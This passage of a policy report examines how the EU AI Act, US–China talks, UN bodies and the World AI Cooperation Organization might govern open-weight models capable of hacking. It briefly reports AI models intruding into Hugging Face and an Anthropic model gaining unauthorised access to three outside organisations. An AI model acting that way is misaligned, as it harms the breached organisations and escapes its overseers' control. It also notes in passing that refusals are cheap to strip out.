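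The compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the change adds to the risk of hacking. Removing a model's refusals takes hardly any compute, and training it on exploits takes more, but still far less than a third of the original compute. Someone in Lyon could therefore publish a version of the model specialised for breaking into networks and stay well under the threshold. The guidelines are not binding and allow case-by-case judgement, so the Commission could argue that such a small change had altered the systemic risk enough to make that person a new provider. Until it does, the Chinese developer's pre-release assessment is probably the only one the Act requires, which is a good reason for that assessment to cover versions others could make with little compute.

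If the company did pass the threshold, it would have to notify the Commission and take on all four duties for its version. Enforcement would be easier than against the Chinese developer, because the company has premises, staff and money in France. A recall would work if the company ran the model only on its own servers, but if it had published the new weights, the Commission would face the same problem as with the original model.

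### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The EU needed more than five years to reach the point where it could fine a developer.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act, with no specific rules for general-purpose models |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models |
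| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over these models begin |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |

The whole process took about nine times as long as the upper estimate of the capability lag. That comparison is a little unfair, because lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models only during the negotiations, and each new model does not require a new law. The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after it could start enforcing the rules. Nobody yet knows how long it would take to get from a request to a restriction, because no publicly known case has reached that stage.

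The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, did not change these dates. 高雅 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, so it has until the 2027 deadline in the table to comply. GLM-5.2 and the Kimi K3 models came out later and have no such grace period.

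Most large American developers accepted the Code. The list of signatories that the European Commission (2025) published that August included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on the list, and there is no sign that one has joined since. Chinese model developers also did not sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August 2026. The Act still binds Chinese developers, who must show in some other way that they comply.

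DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 nevertheless follows the Code closely in its choice of risks. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the Code's four: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. DeepSeek has the same four headings, except that Yicai Global's summary mentions only chemical and biological threats under the last. DeepSeek also uses the EU's term "systemic risk", so the resemblance is unlikely to be an accident. The procedures differ more, because how strictly DeepSeek treats a model depends on how it compares with competing models, whereas the Code requires a full assessment of every model with systemic risk. A model in DeepSeek's lowest tier would still need that assessment if its training had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

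The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 developers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September but did not publish a list of recipients. Cornelißen writes that most went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the office. That description could well fit Chinese developers of open models, though nobody has confirmed that any of them received a request.

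The publicly known cases involve closed American models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office sent requests about the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including where the EU was affected. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier had said in September that it could recall models "in extreme cases". No recall has followed, and the Commission has not announced a restriction or fine against a developer of open models.

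Staffing is one constraint on enforcement. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts behind the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the office's safety unit. By October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post.

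The EU has begun to test models itself. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) reported in October that the EU was also testing Chinese open-weight models and planned to automate parts of its response to cyber incidents. For models that are already public, the results will probably be more useful to European network operators than to any lawyers drafting a recall.

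## Talks between the United States and China

The European Union can test a Chinese model and fine its developer, but only the Chinese government is well placed to keep the weights off the internet. The American government has similar influence over the companies with the strongest closed models. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Nothing they have made public mentions open weights.

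### Why these two governments matter most

In the British and American tests, the best open-weight models were Chinese and the best closed models were American. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that people have built more than 200,000 other models on Alibaba's Qwen family. This suggests that American companies largely determine when a new hacking ability first appears, while Chinese companies largely determine when anyone can download a model that has it.

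If both governments promised to withhold dangerous weights, China would give up much more than the United States. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese developers give models away to sell the cloud services, chips and training that go with them. For example, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company, and Moonshot's revenue from paid access reportedly tripled after the release. The leading American developers earn their money from closed models, so they lose little by not publishing their best weights.

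### The incentives as a game

Suppose each government decides whether to let its developers publish the weights of models that are very good at hacking. If only one country publishes, it gains 3 points in customers and influence, and the other loses 3. If both publish, these effects cancel out. Criminals and terrorists need only one good model, so a release by either country harms both equally, and a second release adds no further harm. The table gives the totals for two levels of harm, using invented numbers.

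| Choice | Harm of 2 to each country | Harm of 5 to each country |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | US 0, China 0 | US 0, China 0 |
| Only the US publishes | US 1, China −5 | US −2, China −8 |
| Only China publishes | US −5, China 1 | US −8, China −2 |
| Both publish | US −2, China −2 | US −5, China −5 |

Each country always does better when the other holds back. But when the harm is 2, each also does better by publishing, whatever the other does. By publishing, China gets 1 instead of 0 if the United States holds back, and −2 instead of −5 if the United States publishes. The United States faces the same payoffs, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both publish and get −2, although both would get 0 if they held back.

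When the harm is 5, a country that publishes alone gets −2, so it prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. It still prefers to publish if it expects the other to publish. Game theorists call this an assurance game because the players want the same outcome and mainly need confidence in each other. Here, a government should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 60% likely to do so. This threshold is the market effect divided by the harm (3/5), so if the harm rose to 10, 30% would be enough.

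Several things could change the outcome:

- **Who gets attacked.** If Chinese officials expect criminals to attack mainly American targets, they may put China's harm at 2 even when the American figure is 5. China would then publish whatever the United States did, and the United States would have no reason to hold back.
- **What restraint costs.** If the market effect fell from 3 to 1, even a harm of 2 would make this an assurance game, with a required confidence of 50%. The United States could lower China's cost by offering chips, or early warning of flaws that closed models find in software both countries use.
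- **Other countries.** If a developer elsewhere published an equally capable model, both countries would suffer the harm anyway and would gain nothing by holding back.
- **Repetition.** Developers release new models every few months, so a country that publishes now can expect the other to publish next time. When the harm is 2, publishing first gains 1 point once and then costs 2 in every later round. Holding back is the better choice for a government that values each round at least a third as much as the one before it.

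Repetition helps only with models that are still unpublished. The game also leaves out the fact that the two governments hack each other. Each may want its own agencies to have a capability that it wants to keep from criminals.

The United States has been making restraint harder for China. It tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips just before the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington has grievances too. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported in May that a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

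### What the governments wrote and what officials said

The AI talks began within trade negotiations. Delegations led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also discussed AI when they met in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Neither article gives details of the discussion.

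Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met at the White House four days later. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Xi proposed that the two countries continue the dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI, and Trump agreed that they should keep talking because AI concerns the future of humanity.

Both governments then committed in writing to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government promised one "in November 2026". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details.

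Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which events would justify using it. Almost eight weeks later, the governments still had not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

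Chinese officials apparently meant to settle such questions in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cites people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been too short in September. The state-affiliated account expected the next round to discuss how to grade AI risks and what counts as a serious loss of control. It also expected the two sides to work out which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. The third topic it listed was giving China and other countries a fuller part in discussions of AI, and it did not list open weights.

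Treasury Secretary Bessent described a slightly different agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not oblige anyone to use the methods, but it is the closest that either government has publicly come to addressing the problem of open weights, since a test before release is the last chance to stop a dangerous model from spreading.

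Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) gives Trump's phrase as "joint guardrails" and says he offered no details. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting doesn't mention guardrails. It says Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI "always under human control", and Trump named AI, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

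The next day Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's report does not mention this agreement. A week later neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

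The points in the public record therefore have very different standing.

| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Written statements by both governments, September |
| A channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments, September |
| AI always under human control | Xi's words in China's report, November |
| "Minimum" or "joint" guardrails | Trump's account, November |
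| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's account, November |
| Exchanging methods of testing before release | Bessent's expectation before the November meeting |

The dialogue is known to have met once, on 20 September. There is no public sign that the November round took place. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) still described it as due that month in the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as a round, but neither has said so.

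Negotiators may have raised open weights in private. If they did, it had no visible effect, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the month when the second round was due. The leaders have another opportunity in December, when Xi is expected in Miami for the G20 summit. Trump is unlikely to offer binding rules there. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails that might erase the United States' lead, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports a similar position on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

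### Starting with criminals and terrorists

Some researchers want the two countries to begin with the risk that criminals or terrorists will use AI for serious attacks, which neither government wants. This would be easier to agree on than limits on state hacking, because neither side would have to give up a weapon or admit to having one.

In January 2026, Kyle Chan and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution and two Chinese co-authors argued that the United States and China should work together to reduce AI risks from non-state actors. According to *AI risks from non-state actors*, a summary of their paper by the Mexican university UDLAP, AI gives small groups technical skills that only states and specialists used to have, and it makes attacks harder to trace. In their view, the two countries can do the most about this because they have most of the leading models and computing power,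 and both would suffer if an attack disrupted electricity or banking. The paper proposes shared safety standards, the exchange of information about threats, and hotlines.

Shared standards are meant to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which attackers choose whichever model has the weakest protection. Open-weight models raise this problem because a strict American standard achieves little if an equally capable Chinese model refuses nothing. A shared standard would have to limit what published models can do as well as specify which requests they should refuse.

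The information exchange would cover attempts to misuse models, such as malicious prompts. Companies can collect these prompts from their hosted services, and a company may recognise a seemingly harmless pattern as misuse once another company has reported it. Nobody can collect prompts from a private copy of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2. For these models, the useful information would come from victims and investigators, who could report, for example, the traces that an attack framework leaves on a network.

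A hotline would help most when a government is unsure who is attacking. If AI agents running on servers in China started shutting down hospitals in Ohio, American officials would need to know quickly whether the Chinese state was responsible. A denial from Chinese officials would prove little, but they could also shut down the servers, which would help whether or not the denial was true.

The incident channel agreed in September could serve this purpose if the governments defined "incident" broadly enough. Yuyuan Tantian's account focuses on models that escape human control. A definition limited to such cases would exclude a criminal using a model under their control to rob a bank, or a developer publishing a model with a dangerous new ability.

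Others have suggested measures beyond those in UDLAP's summary. In an interview that Ma quotes, John Quelch, the American president of Duke Kunshan University in China, recommends cooperation on risk assessment and model testing as well as incident notices. Abiri points out that incident notices help only after something has gone wrong, and wants the talks to cover next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

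These ideas could be combined into a modest procedure. The two governments would first agree on what level of hacking ability is dangerous, such as completing an attack on a particular simulated network without help. Each country's own laboratory would then run the same test on domestic models before their weights were released, and tell the other side only whether a model exceeded the limit. Neither country would have to hand over an unreleased model. The procedure would still need a rule for models that exceed the limit, and that rule would be the first part of the procedure to burden China.

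Even this narrow start has a main category that is hard to apply, because the attackers in the best-documented campaigns of 2026 were neither clearly criminals nor clearly officials. Investigators tied both Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 to China. Beijing would probably deny any connection, and might then have to treat the groups as criminals or explain why it did not. Washington would hesitate to share its evidence, because doing so could show the attackers how it had found them.

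Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might be slow and that California could go first. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the state, so it could be useful for trying out common tests, but it cannot make commitments for American intelligence agencies or relax export controls on chips.

### Amodei's condition and the Chinese reply

According to Reuters, as cited by Ma, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote on 6 December that the American industry should not pause AI development except as part of a global pause that included China. In the game above, this is a player who will hold back only if the other does. The position makes sense for a country that would lose its lead by pausing alone and still face the same danger.

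The position is also convenient for Anthropic, which can support a pause in principle without slowing down, as long as nobody expects China to agree. Amodei was talking about developing models, which is much harder to check than publishing them. A government can see within hours that a company has released weights, but training happens inside data centres that may also be doing other work. China could agree to hold back the most dangerous weights without agreeing to stop building better models.

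The reply came from Chinese academics and state media, not from the government. Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications told Ma that Amodei's argument used safety as a tool and applied zero-sum thinking to a risk that everyone faces. Another expert in the article agreed that AI risks should be taken seriously, but objected to using "security" to justify technological blockades and protect a dominant position.

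This suspicion has some basis. Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models and would benefit from restrictions on them. American officials have also combined talks on safety with new limits on chips, so Chinese officials cannot easily distinguish concern about misuse from competition.

But the danger could be real whatever a company's motive. The British government's tests of K3.1 Pro do not rely on Amodei's claims, and MiniMax has reported dangerous abilities in its own model, M4. Ma's article dismisses the "so-called safety risks" of open models but also praises MiniMax for withholding some of M4's abilities and delaying the release of its weights. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also reportedly announced new restrictions against misuse. Liu describes the trend as "stricter release thresholds for frontier systems" rather than an end to open releases.

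Chinese developers are thus already accepting some of the restraint that American critics want, without a treaty. American officials could encourage this by treating the delays as a reason to ease pressure on these companies. The threat of sanctions gives Moonshot no reason to hold back a dangerous model if it will face them either way.

### What each side could check

A promise not to publish certain weights is unusually easy to check, because a public release is visible to everyone. Sharma reports, for example, that Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, the deadline it had promised to meet. Once a Chinese model's weights are public, American testers can, without Beijing's permission, measure its hacking ability and try to restore anything the developer removed. A secret transfer of the weights to a few customers would be much harder to detect, but it would give fewer people access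 to the model.

Testers can sometimes also examine a model before its weights are published, as they did with K3. This is possible only if the developer launches the service first and the public version has the same abilities as the weights, which may not be true of M4.

The two governments could check part of each other's testing with a digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file is altered. The developer would give both governments the fingerprint of the weights that its national laboratory had tested. After the weights were published, anyone could recompute the fingerprint to confirm that they were the same ones, then repeat the test. A laboratory that had reported a dangerous model as safe would risk exposure within weeks. Because the weights would already be public, the check would deter cheating on later models but would not undo the damage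 from this one.

China is at a disadvantage because it would have to trust American companies about nearly everything concerning their unreleased models, including what the models can do and who is using them. American laboratories can examine the complete weights of China's best open models, but Chinese laboratories can at most use the public versions of American closed models, with their filters on. British testers have had access to Mythos 5 without those filters, but there is no sign that Chinese testers have.

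The United States faces the same difficulty with MiniMax's internal models and with the abilities MiniMax offers only to approved Chinese institutions. Keeping these from the public makes them harder for criminals to get. But American officials cannot tell whether any of the institutions work for Chinese intelligence, just as Chinese officials cannot tell what American federal agencies do with Mythos 5. When a country withholds a model for safety, its rival may reasonably suspect that the country is saving the model for its own hackers.

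Incident notices would also depend on trust, because a government that receives none cannot tell whether nothing happened or the other side chose not to report an incident. It could compare the notices it does receive with what companies, victims and security firms later disclose, and after a year or two it would have some idea of how honest the other side had been. This check would not work for incidents that stay inside a laboratory, because there would be no outside disclosures to compare.

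## United Nations bodies and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Talks between the United States and China leave out the other 191 members of the United Nations, whose networks attackers can also target with a published model. Several existing bodies include these countries. The UN has a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, a permanent forum on how states behave in cyberspace, a treaty on cybercrime, and a research institute that studies how AI reaches armed groups and criminals. In July 2026, China and 28 other states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is open to any state. None of these bodies can stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, but some could help countries deal with the consequences.

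### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly decided in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss AI governance. It settled the terms of both in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. They include eight people from Africa and two each from the United States and China. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

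The United Nations panel assesses evidence, and its findings must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can warn that open weights carry a risk but cannot tell governments to restrict them. In its preliminary report, the panel calls it important to close the safety gap between open and closed models as open ones approach abilities that could threaten national infrastructure. It also finds that most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and suggests that national or regional safety institutes could help.

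Open weights make it easier for the panel to obtain independent test results. With closed models, government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Anyone with enough hardware can test Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the panel could ask several laboratories to do so and publish the results for countries that have no laboratory of their own. The quickest way to publish them would be in the short thematic briefs the panel plans to issue between its main reports.

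The panel's main reports are slower. It released the preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Moonshot launched Kimi K3 fifteen days after the preliminary report, and the much stronger K3.1 Pro three months after that.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum for governments, was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations, which gave delegates five days to read the panel's findings. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) describes three problems facing the Dialogue: countries may share the benefits of AI unequally, a few actors control the infrastructure, and national rules may conflict. It does not list misuse by criminals as a separate problem, though the topic could come up under any of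 the three.

The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and has no enforcement power. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that the UN's current AI initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. The Dialogue could still agree on a common expectation, such as that developers retrain a model for hacking and test the result before publishing its weights. A regulator in Kenya or Brazil could then cite that expectation when questioning a developer, though the developer would be free to ignore it.

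### Between civilian AI and military AI

UN diplomats have tended to discuss civilian and military AI separately, which leaves little room for civilian models used as weapons, such as a model that a company publishes for programmers and a ransomware gang uses for break-ins. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, trace this gap to the scope of each negotiation. The Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue, largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI because its negotiators were not supposed to deal with military uses. Diplomats working on autonomous weapons, meanwhile, have concentrated on systems that armies develop.

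Boulanin and colleagues see managing these risks as a collective action problem, in which each company has less reason to be careful if its competitors are not. They want governments to set minimum standards and international organisations to help countries pool resources for testing.

The UN forum closest to the subject deals with state conduct in cyberspace. Its working group, open to every UN member, met from 2021 to 2025 and adopted its final report by consensus. According to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, the report notes that language models have made malicious activity easier, for instance by generating malware, and that the security of AI systems matters. The European Union and several developing countries wanted to give new AI threats priority. The United States and Israel opposed discussing them in depth, which they considered outside the mandates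 of the group and its successor.

That successor is a permanent body called the Global Mechanism. It inherits 11 voluntary norms that governments agreed in 2015, none of which mentions AI models. Under one of them, states should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques. China could fairly reply that K3.1 Pro is a general-purpose model that people mostly use for ordinary work. The norm applies more naturally to a program built to produce malware, which China's draft export rules would ban anyway.

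Under another norm, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace. This applies whatever kind of model the attackers use. If a group runs K3.1 Pro on rented servers in Malaysia to attack hospitals in Chile, Chile can tell the Malaysian government where the servers are and ask it to act. The norms also encourage states to help each other after attacks on critical infrastructure and to share information about software flaws and their remedies. Applying these norms is a more practical way to deal with open models than arguing over whether a model counts as a malicious tool.

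However, states that ignore the norms face no consequences. The Security Council could respond to a serious attack, but its members rarely agree on cyber operations, and the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. The Council is unlikely to condemn the campaigns of Vapor Panda or Storm-0940, for example, given their links to China. Work on the norms has slowed greatly because every member has to agree.

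### What the cybercrime convention could reach

The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, five years after it called for negotiations. The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, where the European Union and more than 60 states, including China and Russia, signed it. The United States did not sign. The convention enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and at the end of 2025 it had far fewer than 40.

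Its most useful provisions for AI-assisted attacks concern the attackers. Member countries must criminalise breaking into computers, intercepting private data or disrupting systems without authorisation, whatever tool the intruder uses. They must also help each other collect electronic evidence. If the group attacking Chilean hospitals rents its servers in Malaysia, and both countries have joined, Chilean investigators can ask Malaysia to preserve the server records before the hosting company deletes them. Those records might show which model the group ran and who paid for the servers.

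Supplying a model could be a crime under Article 11, which covers the misuse of devices, including computer programs. The article applies only if the program was designed or adapted primarily to commit one of the convention's hacking offences and the supplier intends someone to use it for that purpose. It also excludes tools for authorised testing or for protecting a system.

Moonshot almost certainly did not commit this offence by publishing K3.1 Pro. The company built a general-purpose model, and knowing that some users will misuse it is not the same as intending them to. Someone who trained K3.1 Pro on exploits and sold the result on a criminal forum as a tool for robbing banks would be much easier to prosecute. A person who removes a model's refusals and uploads it with no stated purpose falls between these cases. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, which would be difficult because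 the modified model would have many lawful uses. Intent would also be difficult to prove for ARTEX's developer, who published it for authorised security testing.

The convention may also deter some researchers who find flaws before criminals do. During the negotiations, human rights groups and technology companies objected that governments could use it to justify surveillance and to prosecute security researchers. A researcher who uses an open model to look for flaws in a company's website without permission may break the law even if they mean well. Countries can exempt good-faith research in their own laws, and whether they do will affect how much defenders benefit from open models.

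### UNIDIR's work on how AI spreads

In August 2025, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) began studying how AI reaches armed groups and criminals. Its *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) says earlier discussions had mostly reduced the problem to autonomous weapons falling into the wrong hands. The project instead divides the AI supply chain into software, hardware and skilled people, and looks for points where an outsider could gain access.

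The project has two case studies, one on commercial drones that people convert into weapons and one on malicious uses of language models, especially open-source ones. Customs officers and manufacturers have some chance to notice an armed group acquiring drones, because the group needs a separate drone for each attack and has to get it across borders, but they have no such chance when the group downloads a language model.

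UNIDIR wants to know how non-state groups can access, repurpose, develop and misuse AI. In 2026, attackers mostly accessed existing models, open or closed, and repurposed them with frameworks such as ARTEX. Almost no criminal group could afford to develop a leading model from scratch, but training an existing open model on exploits costs far less.

*Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a UNIDIR article dated 17 November, examines the growing risk that malicious non-state groups will acquire open-source AI and why policy has not kept pace with innovation. It appeared 15 months after UNIDIR announced the project and in the same month as the weights of K3.1 Pro. GLM-5.2 and both Kimi K3 models came out during those 15 months, which makes it plausible that policy is lagging.

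UNIDIR's second phase, planned for 2026, was to assess how well existing arms-control measures would work against AI and recommend improvements to governments, international bodies and companies. The measures include export controls, information-sharing agreements and national law enforcement. Export controls look least promising for open weights because American law exempts published information and the Chinese draft would too. Sharing information about attacks is more promising because it remains useful after a model has spread. As a research institute, UNIDIR can recommend such measures but cannot require anyone to adopt them.

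### Who joined the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, at a ceremony attended by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. WAICO is not part of the UN, but the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

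Eight more states signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37 signatories.

| Region | Signatories by the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia (16) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
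| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

By November, Chinese officials counted 38 founding members. The July list did not include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India or any member of the European Union. It also left out many developing countries, including Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Argentina. *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) reports that officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that followed the signing. Many governments therefore came to Shanghai without joining. Kenya is the only country on the July list that was also a founding member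 of the international network of AI safety institutes.

WAICO did not yet legally exist when China ratified the agreement on 6 November, in a decision published by 新华网. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, and China's was the first, according to the foreign ministry, quoted by 第一财经. The low threshold lets the organisation start quickly but could also let very few members make its decisions. The council normally decides by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, with at least two-thirds of all members present. With three members, two could hold a meeting, and one could pass a decision if the other abstained. With 38, the council would need 26 members present, and if all of them voted, 18 could pass a decision.

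### Whether WAICO can control risk

According to Magliveras, the agreement gives WAICO four broad aims: to develop AI that serves people and is available to all, to build a fair environment for international cooperation, to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI, and to deal with AI's risks together. WAICO's work covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, training people, coordinating rules and technical standards, and encouraging members to develop an "open-source ecosystem" together.

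WAICO's remit therefore includes risk, but none of these functions involves testing a model, inspecting a developer or delaying a release, and most would help open models spread. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) reports that a Chinese official promised China would provide high-performance open-source models to the world. China's draft export rules also come with a promise of easier exports to WAICO members. China set up WAICO partly to distribute its technology, so the organisation is unlikely to begin by restricting that technology.

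Coordinating technical standards might be the exception. WAICO could adopt a common test of hacking ability and ask members to publish the results before their developers release weights. The Chinese government could then apply the standard to the Chinese companies that make the strongest open models. It also takes part in the Global Dialogue, but the United States could object to a text there, whereas in WAICO China and the countries that use Chinese models could agree on a standard among themselves.

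The other members could formally outvote China in the council, but they would find it hard to do so in practice because China is the host, the founder and the main source of the technology they joined to get. WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals if the council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. Without a stricter rule, a developer could help fund the body that wrote the standard for its models. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, considers it an open question whether WAICO will be pluralist or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards.

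Magliveras suggests that WAICO might eventually produce binding rules without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to ignore them. This is possible, but members would have to accept limits they have not yet discussed in public. Until then, WAICO's influence on risk depends almost entirely on what the Chinese government wants from it.

### What developing countries stand to gain and lose

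Developing countries have had little say in decisions about open weights, although those decisions affect them greatly. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main international discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. *Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, makes the same complaint about representation when it argues for WAICO.

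If Zambia's health ministry ran GLM-5.2 on its own server, it would not depend on an American company or on US government decisions. An international rule that stopped open-weight releases would therefore harm Zambia more than the United States, where hospitals can choose from several closed models.

The same ministry is also more vulnerable to attack, because its defences are probably weaker than those of an American hospital chain. Model safeguards also protect it less. The panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and cites scams in East Africa that use local languages and mobile payment services. A developer that tests refusals only in English and Chinese could easily miss this weakness.

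Developing countries therefore need both access to models and help with defence, but the balance varies by country. Brazil has developers, cloud regions and a large banking system to protect. Lesotho must rely on other countries for almost all of its AI. Either country might accept a short delay in the release of a dangerous model if it received early warning of the flaws the model could exploit. Both would have much less reason to accept a delay if only American or Chinese companies received the warning.

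WAICO offers some help with skills. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, mentions 5,000 places on specialised AI courses for developing countries. If all of them went to the 37 members other than China, each country would get an average of about 135. That is small for a national workforce but meaningful for a government's security team, if some of the courses teach network defence.

### Universal membership and slow decisions

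The first argument for universal bodies is legitimacy. If the United States and China agreed to restrict open weights, their decision would affect hospitals, universities and companies in countries that had no part in the talks. Those countries might keep old copies, host banned models or refuse to help enforce the rule. They would have better reasons to cooperate if they had helped to write the rule, especially if it came with money for cyber defence.

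Critics answer that such bodies act too slowly, weaken their texts to reach consensus and have no power over developers. The dates largely support the criticism about speed.

| Body | Starting point | First main result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | General Assembly decision, September 2024 | Preliminary report, July 2026 | 21 months |
| Cybercrime convention | General Assembly mandate, December 2019 | Adopted text, December 2024 | 5 years |
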